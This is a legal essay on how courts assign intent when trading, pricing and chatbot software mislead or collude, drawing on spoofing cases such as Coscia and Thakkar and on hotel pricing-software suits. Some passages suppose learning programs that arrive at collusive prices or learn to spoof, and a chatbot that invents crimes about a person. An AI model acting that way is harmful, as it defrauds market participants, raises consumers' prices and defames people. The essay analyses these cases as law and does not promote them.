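# How Law Assigns Intent When Automated Systems Mislead or Collude

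## What does the law mean by intent, and why does automation strain it?

In law, a person intends a result if they were trying to bring it about or knew it would follow. Many wrongs depend on intent. A false statement to an investor is fraud only if the speaker knew it was false or ignored a serious risk that it was. Two shops that charge the same price break competition law only if they agreed on it. Firms now use software to place orders on financial exchanges, set rents and retail prices, and answer customers' questions. That software can produce misleading orders, matching prices or false statements that no employee planned. Judges and regulators then have to find a person who meant the result, or decide that the wrong does not require intent.

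### The ladder of mental states

Lawyers divide the loose term "intent" into grades. American courts often start from the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, adopted in 1962. Section 2.02, as reproduced by UMKC School of Law, defines four states of mind: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Strict liability, which requires no guilty state of mind, ranks below them.

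A driver who hits a pedestrian acts with purpose if that was the aim. In *Borden v. United States* (2021), a case about which crimes count as violent felonies, Justice Elena Kagan of the U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of someone who drives straight at a neighbour he hates, wanting to hit him. Her example of knowledge was a getaway driver who sees a pedestrian in the road and keeps going. He would prefer a clear road, but he knows the car is practically certain to run the person over.

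A reckless driver is aware of a risk and takes it anyway, for instance by driving 80 miles an hour down a residential street while realising that somebody could step out. Under the Code, the risk must be substantial and unjustifiable, and ignoring it must be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. Good motives do not always justify the risk. Kagan mentions a Texas police officer who was convicted of reckless assault after speeding to a crime scene with the siren off and hitting another patrol car.

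The negligent driver does not notice a danger that a reasonable driver would have noticed, for example because he is looking at the radio and misses a stop sign. The Code requires a gross lapse for crimes, while most civil suits require only an ordinary failure of care. Under strict liability, even a sober, slow and attentive driver would have to pay for the injury. The Code limits this "absolute liability" to minor violations and to offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly intended it.

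Proof of a higher state of mind always satisfies a lower requirement, so a prosecutor who has to show recklessness can do it by showing purpose. Two smaller rules in the Code are directly relevant to software. The first treats awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge of it, unless the person actually believes it does not exist. The second treats a conditional purpose as a purpose, unless the condition removes the harm that the offence exists to prevent. Programs consist largely of conditional instructions ("cancel this order if the price comes close"), and under the second rule the condition alone would not excuse the person who wrote the instruction.

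### Subjective and objective tests

Purpose, knowledge and recklessness are subjective standards, so a court must decide what the driver actually wanted or realised, nearly always by inferring it from circumstances. Under negligence, which is an objective standard, the court compares the driver's conduct with a reasonable person's, regardless of what the driver thought.

Objective tests are common even where lawyers speak of intention. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, point out that in contract law a party's intention is whatever a reasonable person would have understood it to be, even if the party secretly meant something else. They distinguish two techniques that courts use when actual intentions are missing or hard to discover. A court can treat people as if they had intended something, regardless of what they actually intended,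 or it can set intention aside and hold them to a standard of conduct.

Financial law uses a version of recklessness that combines what the actor knew with what should have been obvious. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which polices US futures markets, follows earlier court decisions in defining recklessness as conduct so far below ordinary care that it is very difficult to believe the actor was unaware of it. A federal appeals court said in 1977 that a danger could be either known to the defendant or so obvious that the defendant must have known of it. Another, in 2010, insisted on an inquiry into the defendant's actual state of mind. For a human trader the two versions usually give the same answer, because obviousness is good evidence of awareness. They could give different answers when a program placed the order and no human looked at it, since the danger may have been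 obvious to anyone who had looked, yet nobody was aware of it.

Judges insist on subjective tests in some fields, even though subjective intent is hard to prove. In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to impose strict liability in criminal competition law because lawful business conduct can closely resemble unlawful conduct. Executives afraid of prison for an honest misjudgment might avoid practices that help competition. In defamation law, subjective tests protect speech, because people who risk damages for every innocent error about a politician will say less about politicians.

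### When knowledge counts as intent

In the legal sense, a person can intend a result without wanting it. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the law of civil wrongs, a person intends a consequence if they act with the purpose of producing it or act knowing that it is substantially certain to result. A CALI casebook reprints this definition.

The textbook example is *Garratt v. Dailey*, a 1955 Washington State case in which five-year-old Brian Dailey moved a chair that a woman was about to sit on. The opinion, which appears in Open Casebook's *Liability for Intentionally Inflicted Harm*, adopts the same two routes. It was enough if Brian knew with substantial certainty that she was about to sit where the chair had been, even if he did not want her to fall. The appeal judges sent the case back for a finding on what he knew.

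*Gypsum* applied this reasoning to price fixing but also limited it. Wallboard makers had been phoning one another to check the price a rival was offering a particular customer, which they said they did to comply with a statute on price discrimination. The trial judge told the jury that the law presumes people intend the natural consequences of their acts, so if the calls had the effect of fixing prices, the companies must have intended it. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that instruction, holding that a jury may infer intent from an effect on prices but cannot be required to. The Court also held that prosecutors need not prove a desire to raise prices, since knowledge of the probable consequences is enough. The opinion quotes a treatise on results that are "practically certain" but then settles on "probable", which sounds like a lower bar.

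Firms that run automated systems often have good statistics, which makes substantial certainty seem more useful for establishing intent than it probably is. A company whose chatbot answers millions of questions can be certain that some answers will be false. But fraud and defamation concern a particular statement, and the company can know that one answer in a thousand is wrong without knowing that the answer in question is.

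### What intent does in trading, pricing and false statements

Traders on an exchange cancel orders all the time, often because the price moved or they had already bought enough. A spoofer places an order while intending to cancel it, so that other traders see demand that does not exist and adjust their prices. The two kinds of cancelled order can look identical in the exchange's records, but they differ in what the trader intended when placing the order.

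In 2013 guidance, the CFTC interpreted the statutory ban on spoofing to require more than recklessness, and exempted cancellations made as part of a good-faith attempt to trade. A partly executed order can still be a spoof, and a single order can be enough to break the ban. The federal appeals court in Chicago, the Seventh Circuit, made a similar distinction in the 2017 case summarised in Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Spoofing Conviction Upheld* (2017). It contrasted spoofing with stop-loss orders, which take effect only if the price reaches a set level, and fill-or-kill orders, which lapse unless someone fills them at once. Traders design those orders to execute when certain events occur, whereas a spoofer never wants the order filled.

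Congress banned two other practices alongside spoofing, with different requirements for the trader's state of mind. One ban forbids buying above the lowest available offer or selling below the highest available bid. The CFTC interprets this ban as not requiring intent, although it says it would not pursue a purely accidental one-off trade. The other forbids intentional or reckless disregard for orderly trading in the closing period, when the exchange determines the settlement price.

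In pricing, the mental element lies mainly in the word "agreement". Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits firms from combining to restrain trade, but not from independently arriving at the same price. As Faegre Drinker's *If It Takes Two to Tango, Do They Conspire?* (2007) recounts, the Supreme Court decided in *Theatre Enterprises* (1954) that parallel action alone is lawful, even when each firm knows how the others are likely to respond. A petrol station that raises its price, expecting the station across the road to follow, has therefore not made an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Court applied this rule to the start of a lawsuit, requiring allegations of parallel conduct to come with a context suggesting "a preceding agreement", as quoted in Mondaq's *Court Rejects Traditional "No Set of Facts" Formulation of Conley v. Gibson*.

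*Gypsum* separates two kinds of intent in a conspiracy, the intent to agree and the intent to achieve the agreement's purpose. In a civil case, the plaintiff must prove the agreement but can show an anticompetitive effect instead of an unlawful purpose. In a criminal case, the prosecutor must also prove intent, though several federal appeals courts have since held that for plain price fixing, proof that the defendant knowingly joined the agreement is enough.

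A speaker's state of mind separates fraud from honest error in false statements. English judges have used much the same definition of deceit since *Derry v Peek* (1889), which requires that the speaker knew the statement was false, did not believe it, or did not care whether it was true. Someone who sincerely believed a false statement has not committed deceit, however foolish the belief. The victim may still have a claim for negligent misrepresentation, if the speaker owed a duty of care, or under consumer law, where the test is usually how a reasonable customer would understand the statement. Believing that the conduct was acceptable is different from making an honest mistake about the facts. Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud* describes a ruling that upheld the fraud convictions of several spoofers, including one who had argued that he did not realise spoofing was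 wrong.

The requirements differ enough that the same output from the same program can be unlawful under one heading and lawful under another.

| Wrong | Mental element |
|---|---|
| Price fixing, civil (US) | An agreement, with either an unlawful purpose or an anticompetitive effect |
| Price fixing, criminal (US) | An agreement, plus purpose or knowledge of the probable effect on prices; for plain price fixing, many courts require only that the defendant knowingly joined |
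| Spoofing (US) | Intent, when placing the order, to cancel it before execution; recklessness is not enough |
| Securities fraud (US) | Scienter: intent to deceive or, in most courts, an extreme form of recklessness |
| Deceit | Knowledge that the statement is false, or recklessness about its truth, with intent that someone rely on it |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Lack of reasonable care about accuracy |
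| Consumer deception | Usually none; the test is the likely effect on a reasonable or average consumer |
| Defamation | US: actual malice for public figures, usually negligence for private people. England and Canada: none for the basic claim, though some defences depend on belief or care |

### Where the human stands when software acts

Sometimes a person has a plan and software carries it out. *United States v. Michael Coscia*, a 2017 Seventh Circuit ruling on spoofing, concerned a commodities trader who used pre-programmed algorithms for high-frequency trading and had asked for a program that would work as a decoy. Coscia did not choose each order, and no human could have placed them at that speed. But he chose the pattern in advance, and a court can look for his intent in that choice. The law's usual levels of intent apply here unchanged, as they do to someone who sets a trap and goes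 home.

Intent is harder to assign when competitors share software. Ten landlords might license the same pricing program, which takes in rent data from all of them and recommends a rent to each. The vendor designed the program, each landlord signed up, and somebody at each firm accepted the recommendations or let them take effect. All of these people intended something, but the dispute is over whether the landlords shared an intent. Each may have simply bought a useful tool, pursued its own profit and at most known that its rivals had bought the tool too, which resembles the knowing parallel conduct in *Theatre Enterprises*. Or a landlord that hands over its data and its pricing, aware that its rivals are doing the same, may have joined a common scheme even if the landlords never spoke. Much depends on details such as whether the program pools confidential data and how freely a landlord can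 ignore the recommendation.

A program that learns from experience can cause harm that no person intended. Suppose a firm gives a pricing program the goal of maximising profit. The program tries different prices and shifts towards those that earn more. After many rounds it may settle on high prices that rivals' programs match, although nobody instructed it to. A trading program could in principle learn to spoof in the same way, if placing and cancelling orders happened to be profitable. The people involved chose to run the program and wanted profit, which is lawful, but they neither sought the harmful conduct nor knew about it.

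A chatbot that invents facts is usually this kind of software. Ayres and Balkin imagine a user who asks a language model to list a person's crimes and receives crimes that never happened. The developer did not write the list, and the firm offering the chatbot had not seen it. Ayres and Balkin conclude that asking whether the model acted with actual malice makes no sense, and they would hold the people who build and use such systems to objective standards.

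Automation strains the law most when an offense requires purpose, the most demanding mental state. A firm that releases a learning program while aware of a serious risk may be reckless, and a firm that never tested it may be negligent, even though nobody at either firm aimed to cause the harm. If such a program flooded an exchange with orders and cancelled them near the close, its owner might be charged with reckless disregard for orderly trading but have a complete defense to a spoofing charge.

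The gap can also close over time. A manager who reads a report showing that the program keeps prices high, and leaves it running, does so knowing its effect. That may still not be enough for price fixing, because a manager can know how rivals will react without agreeing with them. For wrongs that depend on knowledge, it can be hard to decide what the company knew, because a company has no mind of its own and the employee who read the report may not be the one who could have switched the program off.

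## How do courts prove a trader's intent when a program placed the orders?

Courts look mainly at the instructions people gave the program. In the leading American case, a jury convicted a trader after hearing what he had asked a programmer to build and how the finished software behaved. Prosecutors later used similar evidence against a programmer who had written a tool for somebody else, but failed to win a conviction.

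### How a spoof works

An exchange keeps an order book, a running list of the prices at which people are offering to buy and sell. In *USA v. Michael Coscia*, Judge Kenneth Ripple (2017) explained spoofing with an example from corn futures, which are contracts to buy or sell corn at a fixed price on a later date. In a smaller version of his example, buyers are bidding for 20 contracts at $3.02 a bushel and sellers are offering 20 at $3.06. A trader wants to buy five contracts at $3.03, which is less than any seller is asking.

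The trader places a genuine order to buy five contracts at $3.03. Almost immediately, he adds three orders to sell 100 contracts each, at $3.06, $3.05 and $3.04. Other traders see only the total number of contracts at each price, so they cannot tell that one person placed all three.

| Price per bushel | Before he arrives | With his large orders showing | After he cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.06 (for sale) | 20 | 120 | 15 |
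| $3.05 (for sale) | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| $3.04 (for sale) | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| $3.03 (wanted) | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| $3.02 (wanted) | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The book now shows 320 contracts for sale and only 25 wanted. One of the sellers at $3.06 concludes that the price is about to fall and sells five contracts at $3.03 while somebody is still paying that much. The trader has now bought his five contracts, and he cancels the 300 he had offered for sale. He then repeats the trick in reverse, with a genuine order to sell five at $3.05 and large buy orders below it, until a buyer pays his price. A corn contract covers 5,000 bushels, so he makes $500 by gaining two cents a bushel on five contracts.

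The large orders were real in that anyone could have accepted them. If somebody had, the trader would have sold 100 contracts he never wanted to sell, so he relied on being able to cancel first.

### Why recklessness is not enough

The Commodity Exchange Act, which governs US futures trading, defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before ...". In its *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), the CFTC interpreted those words to require more than recklessness, because someone who recklessly sends orders that end up cancelled did not intend to cancel them. Congress could have made recklessness enough for spoofing, as it did in the neighbouring ban on disorderly trading near the close.

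The CFTC read the statute just as literally when trading firms asked it to narrow the ban. Some firms wanted the ban to require an intent to mislead the market, and the CFTC refused because the statute contains no such requirement. Others wanted an exemption for any order that was open to acceptance, however briefly, and the CFTC did not adopt that either. The firms' worry was reasonable, because a trader who wants to be sure of covering a delivery may order more than he needs and then cancel the excess. The CFTC's exemption for good-faith attempts to trade probably protects him, but it also means an investigator has to ask why he planned to cancel as well as whether he planned to.

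Prosecutors and regulators can bring other charges over the same trading, and the mental state they must prove depends on the charge. For traditional price manipulation in commodities, courts require specific intent to create an artificial price, which is a form of purpose. CFTC Rule 180.1, a newer rule against deceptive schemes, follows the wording of the main securities fraud rule and requires only recklessness.

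US securities law has no separate offence of spoofing, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, relies on general bans on fraud and manipulation. Its main fraud rule requires scienter. Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act bans manipulative trading done for the purpose of inducing others to buy or sell. Section 17(a) of the Securities Act covers fraud in the offer or sale of securities. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980) that the SEC must prove scienter under the section's first paragraph but only negligence under the second and third. Criminal prosecutors still have to prove a willful violation.

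A firm that carelessly releases a trading program could therefore face an SEC claim if the program's orders mislead people who buy shares. In the futures market, the same carelessness would be neither spoofing nor fraud, but the CFTC might pursue the firm for poor supervision, as it did in 2017 with Logista Advisors, an energy trading firm whose employee had repeatedly spoofed.

### What Michael Coscia asked for

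Coscia commissioned two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, and ran them for about ten weeks from August 2011. They placed a small order, sometimes for only five contracts, on one side of the market and then much larger orders on the other, at prices moving steadily towards that of the small order. One round of copper trading took about two-thirds of a second. The software sold five contracts with the help of large buy orders, then bought five back at a lower price while showing 184 contracts for sale. Coscia made $1.4 million by repeating the process tens of thousands of times.

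Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs, gave the most direct evidence of Coscia's plan. He testified that Coscia wanted them to act "[l]ike a decoy" and to "pump [the] market", which Park understood to mean provoking a reaction from other traders' algorithms. The programs cancelled the large orders under any of three conditions: a set time had passed, usually measured in milliseconds; part of a large order had traded; or the small orders had traded in full. The second condition is hard to reconcile with wanting to trade the large orders, because the programs withdrew them as soon as somebody began to accept one.

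Coscia's own explanation was weak. In a CFTC deposition, he said he had noticed more trading when one side of the market was larger than the other. Asked why the programs protected only the large orders from being filled, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial he added that the small orders carried less risk and that he had thought the reason was common sense. But if the large orders were too risky to trade, it is hard to see why he placed hundreds of thousands of them.

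Coscia's trading records matched the program's design. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of his small orders were filled, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders. The jury convicted him on every count of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the judge sentenced him to 36 months in prison.

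On appeal, Coscia argued that his orders could not be fraudulent because anyone could trade against them, and thousands of trades had gone through. Ripple, writing for the Seventh Circuit, replied that the deception lay in the false appearance of a moving market. Coscia also objected that the government distinguished orders meant to trade in certain circumstances from orders meant to be cancelled in certain circumstances, when any conditional order fits both descriptions. The court answered that Coscia always intended to cancel the large orders, which is slightly too strong, since a few did trade. The better reason is that, unlike a stop-loss order, Coscia's large orders were set to be cancelled at any sign of a trade.

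The court treated Coscia as the person who placed the orders and the programs as his tools, so it needed no theory of machine intent. It read the cancellation triggers as evidence of his intent. Automation may have helped the prosecution, because a trader who cancels orders by hand can claim to have changed his mind each time, while Coscia had set the conditions for cancelling in advance. This approach depends on a person having chosen the pattern, so it is much less useful against a program that learns to manipulate on its own. European market-abuse rules cover that case more easily because they focus on the signal an order sends.

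The appeal judges viewed the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution and asked only whether a rational jury could have found that Coscia intended to cancel his orders. Ripple wrote that no single piece of evidence necessarily established spoofing. The ruling supports convictions on this sort of combined evidence, but does not establish that a lopsided fill rate would be enough by itself.

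### Is a high cancellation rate a defence?

Coscia pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, and asked how anyone could tell his intent from theirs. His point about cancellation rates is fair, since a trader who quotes prices all day may cancel nearly every order without deceiving anyone.

Even if traders cancel 98% of orders across the market, so that about one order in 50 leads to a trade, that average does not explain why Coscia's software treated his small and large orders so differently. On the Chicago exchange, roughly one in 1,250 of his large orders led to a trade, compared with more than one in three of his small ones. A compliance director at Intercontinental Exchange, another market where he used the programs, testified that traders normally place orders of about the same size and cancel them at about the same rate. He had found nobody else in that period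 whose cancellation rates for small and large orders were completely different.

Other courts have been wary of inferring intent from cancellations. Ripple discussed a 2016 decision in which a federal judge in Chicago rejected the idea that cancelling an order proves the trader never meant to execute it. He also discussed a 2009 prosecution in Texas over propane bids, where the judge found nothing misleading because the defendants were willing to honour every bid and did so when sellers accepted. Ripple distinguished both cases because neither involved a program built to create a false impression while avoiding trades in the large orders.

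The defence is stronger when the government has only a statistical pattern. In 2023 the CFTC sued Logista again, along with its chief executive, over hundreds of oil and gas futures trades in early 2020. It alleged that the chief executive's suspect orders made up, on average, more than 80% of the contracts showing at their price level. According to A&O Shearman's *CFTC Agrees To Dismiss With Prejudice Spoofing Action Against Energy Trading Firm* (2025), the defendants argued that the documents did not support the CFTC's theory and that the agency was relying mainly on an economist who had never traded commodity futures. They also said the orders resembled other traders' orders in a fast-moving energy market. In December 2025 the CFTC agreed to drop the case permanently, before the judge had ruled on those arguments. The dismissal is not a precedent, and the agency may have had other reasons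 for it, but it suggests that these cases may be much harder to finish without a witness like Park.

### Order patterns and private notes in recent cases

The CFTC still infers intent from order patterns when defendants are willing to settle. In May 2026 the CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)* found that Sidney Lebental, who ran a trading desk at a large bank, had spoofed on about 50 occasions in 2019. He would place a genuine order for US government bonds and then a large order on the other side of the market for bond futures, whose price moves with the bonds. Once the genuine order had traded, he cancelled the second. The CFTC describes no code or messages, and infers from this sequence that he intended from the start to cancel the second order. Lebental agreed to pay $200,000 and stop trading futures for a month, without admitting the findings.

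Mondo Visione's *CFTC Sanctions Colorado Trader And Illinois Company To Pay $200,000 For Spoofing* (2025) reported that a September 2025 settlement with Brett Falloon, a Colorado trader, and the firm he traded for also came to $200,000. *CFTC Sanctions Colorado Trader for Futures Spoofing on CME* (Banares, 2025) reported that Falloon's alleged spoof orders contained five times as many contracts as his legitimate orders. These settlements are good evidence of what the CFTC considers enough to show intent, but weaker evidence of what a jury would accept, because nobody tested the inference of intent at trial.

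Written evidence of a plan makes intent much easier to infer. In June 2026 Mingran Wang, a California fund founder, pleaded guilty to securities fraud after prosecutors accused him of more than 3,000 instances of spoofing. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell described notes that investigators said they had found on his computer. They included an instruction to "[r]andomize the pattern as much as possible" and sketches of a cover story in which he had never heard of spoofing. The SEC (2026) said Wang had also admitted trying to "walk the price up" to his advantage.

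The charges against Wang did not depend on software, but a comment in a program's code or a note explaining a setting could be evidence of intent, as his notes were. Varying the size and timing of orders makes a statistical case harder to build, but an instruction to vary them to hide the pattern is itself evidence of intent. The SEC charged Wang under section 17(a)(3), which requires only negligence, as well as under provisions that require scienter or purpose, although his notes left it little need for the lower standard.

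### What must the programmer know?

Jitesh Thakkar ran Edge Financial Technologies, a small Illinois company that wrote trading software. In 2011 he took on a London customer, Navinder Sarao, who wanted a custom program for trading futures on the S&P 500 share index. Sarao's trading had allegedly contributed to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices fell sharply within minutes, and he later pleaded guilty to spoofing. The case centred on one of the program's features, called "Back-of-Book".

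The exchange filled orders at each price in the sequence they arrived. If a trader made an order larger, even by one contract, it moved to the back of the queue. Back-of-Book exploited this rule by repeatedly reducing Sarao's order by one contract and raising it again as other orders arrived, which kept it last in line. If somebody traded against part of it, the software immediately cancelled the rest. Sarao could therefore leave an order for hundreds of contracts on display with little chance of having to honour it.

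The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2018) relied heavily on written records. Sarao had emailed Thakkar that the order should disappear "when the first clip is hit into it", meaning at the first trade of any size. He had also written that the constant one-contract changes "started to look a little strange" and asked that the order adjust only when larger orders came in. In the contract he drafted, Thakkar noted that Sarao "doesn't want to be hit" on these orders. The design looks suspicious because few honest traders would pay for a program that loses their place in the queue. Thakkar also kept the right to resell the program, which the CFTC presented as a sign that he saw its value to other traders, but which could equally suggest that he thought he had built an ordinary product.

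The Justice Department charged Thakkar with conspiracy and with aiding and abetting Sarao's spoofing. It was the department's first spoofing prosecution of anyone other than a trader, according to Perkins Coie's *Bellwether Spoofing Case Goes to Trial in Chicago* (2019). Sarao testified for the government that Thakkar knew enough about trading to realise what the software was for. But he conceded that the two had never agreed to spoof, that he did not think they were colluding in a crime, and that he alone decided when to place and cancel orders. The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy mid-trial for lack of evidence of an agreement. The jury then split ten to two in his favour on the remaining charges, and prosecutors dropped the case, according to Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019).

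Perkins Coie described the test for the remaining charges as whether Thakkar substantially assisted Sarao while knowing, or having reason to know, that Sarao was using the software to spoof. "Reason to know" is an objective standard, lower than the one federal criminal law normally applies to accomplices. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court required an accomplice to intend that the crime take place and to know in advance what it involves. In *Damato v. Hermanson* (1998), the Seventh Circuit set a similar test for civil claims under the Commodity Exchange Act. The defendant must know that the other person intends to break the law, intend to further the violation, and do something to further it.

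A programmer is therefore liable only if he knows that this customer means to spoof and he intends to help. Knowing that a feature could help a spoofer is not enough. He does not need to share the profits or choose any of the trades, although doing neither gives a jury reason to doubt that he was part of the scheme. Thakkar's defence stressed that Edge earned only about $24,000 while Sarao made millions, and that Thakkar, who was not a trader, had simply passed the specifications to his employees.

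The CFTC did better against the company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in its *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2020), found that Edge had built Back-of-Book knowing that Sarao planned to spoof with it. The findings mention emails, phone calls and an online meeting at which Edge employees watched him place orders in a simulation. Edge accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. It paid $72,600, which was its fee plus a penalty of twice the fee, and the CFTC permanently dropped its claims against Thakkar (Rosen, 2020, *CFTC agrees to dismiss Chicagoland software developer Jitesh Thakkar*). The CFTC (2020) called the case a "case of first impression" that established civil liability for companies that help spoofers in this way. Because Edge settled, no court has decided after a contested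 trial that specifications like these prove a programmer's knowledge.

Coscia's programmer, Park, was never charged, although he had heard the words "decoy" and "pump", which sound more incriminating than anything in Thakkar's contract. The prosecutors in Thakkar's case said the difference was that Park had not known Coscia intended to do anything wrong. On that view, a programmer can understand exactly how the software will behave and still not know that the customer is planning a crime.

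## When competitors use the same pricing software, have they agreed to fix prices?

Using the same pricing software as a rival is not, by itself, an agreement to fix prices. American judges have been willing to infer an agreement when competitors knowingly gave the vendor confidential data and the software used everyone's data to recommend a price to each of them. The inference is stronger if the competitors nearly always charged the recommended price. Most of these rulings came early in a lawsuit, when a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so they show what customers must allege but are little evidence of what any hotel or landlord actually did.

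### Why the law asks for an agreement

Price fixing depends on whether competitors agreed on prices, not on whether they wanted higher ones, since every seller does. A hotel that decides alone to raises its rates is not fixing prices, even if it acts out of greed, and it risks losing guests to the hotel next door. Two hotels that agree on a rate remove that risk, even if they do it to save their employees' jobs. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, described the goal of competition law as preserving "independent centers of decision-making".

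Courts treat an agreement between competitors to fix prices as unlawful *per se*, meaning they conclusively presume it is unreasonable. In the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, Judge Carlos Bea (2025) repeated the rule that once plaintiffs prove such an agreement, a court need not examine its effects or the parties' intentions. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefits.

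To prove the mental element of an agreement, plaintiffs must show something like a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Each firm must therefore know of the scheme and join it, but nobody needs to write it down or say it aloud. In a civil price-fixing case, motive matters mainly as evidence that the firms agreed.

In a criminal case, prosecutors must also meet the intent requirement from *Gypsum*, which many courts have relaxed for plain price fixing. David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon's marketplace, agreed on prices with rival sellers and wrote code to carry out the agreement. He pleaded guilty in 2015. His case was straightforward because people, not software, made the agreement. A prosecutor would find it much harder to convict a hotel manager who bought a popular pricing tool and never asked what it did with other hotels' data.

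### Parallel conduct, plus factors and the rim

Parallel conduct, such as matching a rival's price, is lawful by itself. Plaintiffs without direct evidence of an agreement therefore need "plus factors", facts that make an agreement more likely than separate decisions. The Third Circuit looks for a motive to conspire, conduct that would be irrational in a competitive market, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as competitors exchanging assurances. The first two are weaker evidence when there are only a few sellers, because each has reason to avoid a price war even when acting alone.

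In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, the hub is a supplier, customer or agent that deals with all the competitors. Its separate contracts with them do not show that the competitors agreed with each other. Plaintiffs must also prove a rim, which is an agreement among the competitors.

In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court found an agreement among competitors, the "rim" of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, without proof that they had spoken to one another. The manager of a Texas cinema chain had written to eight film distributors, demanding that they impose minimum ticket prices on cinemas showing their films after his. Each letter named all eight recipients, so every distributor knew that its rivals had the same proposal and that it could lose business if it went along and they did not. The Court held that it was enough that the distributors understood the plan called for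 joint action and then took part. In the software cases, the vendor is in the cinema manager's position, and the parties argue about what each customer knew of the others.

### The Las Vegas hotels

In *Gibson*, guests of Las Vegas Strip hotels sued Cendyn, which supplies hotels with pricing software, and several hotel operators, including Caesars and Wynn. Cendyn's main program, GuestRev, uses a hotel's prices and occupancy to recommend room rates at least once a day. According to the guests, Cendyn boasted in its marketing that hotels accepted the recommendations 90% of the time.

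The guests first claimed that the hotels had agreed with one another to license the software and follow its prices. The trial judge found too few facts to suggest such an agreement, and the guests abandoned the claim on appeal. Their remaining argument was that Cendyn's separate licences with each hotel had together raised room prices and so restrained trade.

Bea rejected that argument because the licences did not limit how the hotels competed. They required Cendyn to supply software and the hotels to pay for it, but each hotel could still set its own rates and use other products. He compared Cendyn to a market research firm. If the firm told every hotel that guests like to sleep late after a night at the casino, the hotels might all start charging for a later check-out, but each would still want to win guests from the others. He also thought the guests' theory would lead to absurd results,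 such as making a hotel defend its room rates because it had hired someone to paint the dining room.

The comparison works because the imaginary firm studies customers. A firm that told each hotel how many rooms its neighbour had failed to sell that night would threaten competition more. The guests had not alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data in its recommendations to another, and Bea wrote in a footnote that his analysis "might change" if they had.

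Bea also made clear that hotels could not defend an agreement by saying they were free to reject the recommendations. In 1960, the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a car dealers' association over a nonbinding price list because the dealers had agreed to use it as a starting point. Bea left open whether a firm restrains trade when, acting on its own, it gives a vendor binding control of its prices.

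The Ninth Circuit declined to reconsider *Gibson*, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Says No Dice To AI Casino Hotel Pricing Antitrust Rehearing* (2025), and the Supreme Court refused to review the decision in April 2026. The refusal leaves *Gibson* in force in the western states but does not mean the Supreme Court agreed with it.

### The Atlantic City hotels

A separate group of guests sued Cendyn and the operators of casino-hotels in Atlantic City, New Jersey, over the same family of products, which the Third Circuit calls Rainmaker. These guests kept their hub-and-spoke claim. They alleged that Rainmaker continuously collected private prices and occupancy figures directly from each hotel's computer system. They also alleged that it analysed each hotel's data "along with" the same data from competing hotels and produced "optimal" room rates several times a day.

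The trial judge and the appeal judges disagreed about what the words "along with" meant. The trial judge thought the guests hinted that Cendyn pooled the hotels' data but avoided alleging it plainly, and dismissed the case. The appeal judges read the same passages as alleging that Cendyn pooled the data. They also thought it unfair to require the guests to explain in detail how private software works before they could obtain documents from its maker.

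According to the guests, the software loaded its rates into the hotels' systems automatically, and the hotels charged the recommended rate 90% of the time. All sides accepted that a hotel could change a rate, but the guests alleged that only selected employees could do so, that Cendyn reserved overrides for times of "need and extreme circumstances", and that it scored each hotel on how often it used them. The hotels argued that they had final authority over their rates. The court answered, much as Bea had, that firms fix prices by agreeing on them, even if they do not always charge what they agreed. It added that the guests' case might have failed if the hotels had routinely departed from the recommendations.

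The guests also relied on official figures for room prices and occupancy. Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' combined occupancy fell by 8% while their room revenue rose by about 22%. In 2022 they rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 but charged 25% more for them. By 2019, average daily rates at individual hotels had risen by $15 to $60. One of the hotels, Hard Rock, opened in 2018 and did not fit the pattern. Its occupancy mostly rose, and its prices showed no clear trend.

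The judges found this striking because a casino-hotel has an unusually strong reason to fill its rooms. In 2019, gambling brought in about 55% of the industry's revenue in Atlantic City and rooms only about 19%, so a hotel with empty rooms would normally cut its rates to bring in gamblers. Keeping rates high would make sense if each hotel knew the others would not undercut it, and the court wrote that it could "think of no other explanation".

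The Atlantic City figures are consistent with an agreement, but they don't seem strong enough to prove one. Prices rose sharply across the American economy between 2019 and 2022, and the pandemic disrupted travel during those years. Each hotel might also have learned separately, by using better software, that it had been charging too little for rooms. Bea heard a similar complaint that the Las Vegas hotels had stopped trying to fill their rooms and begun charging more, and he saw nothing anticompetitive in a firm trying to maximise its profit. An economist would want to compare the Atlantic City figures with those from similar hotels that did not use the software.

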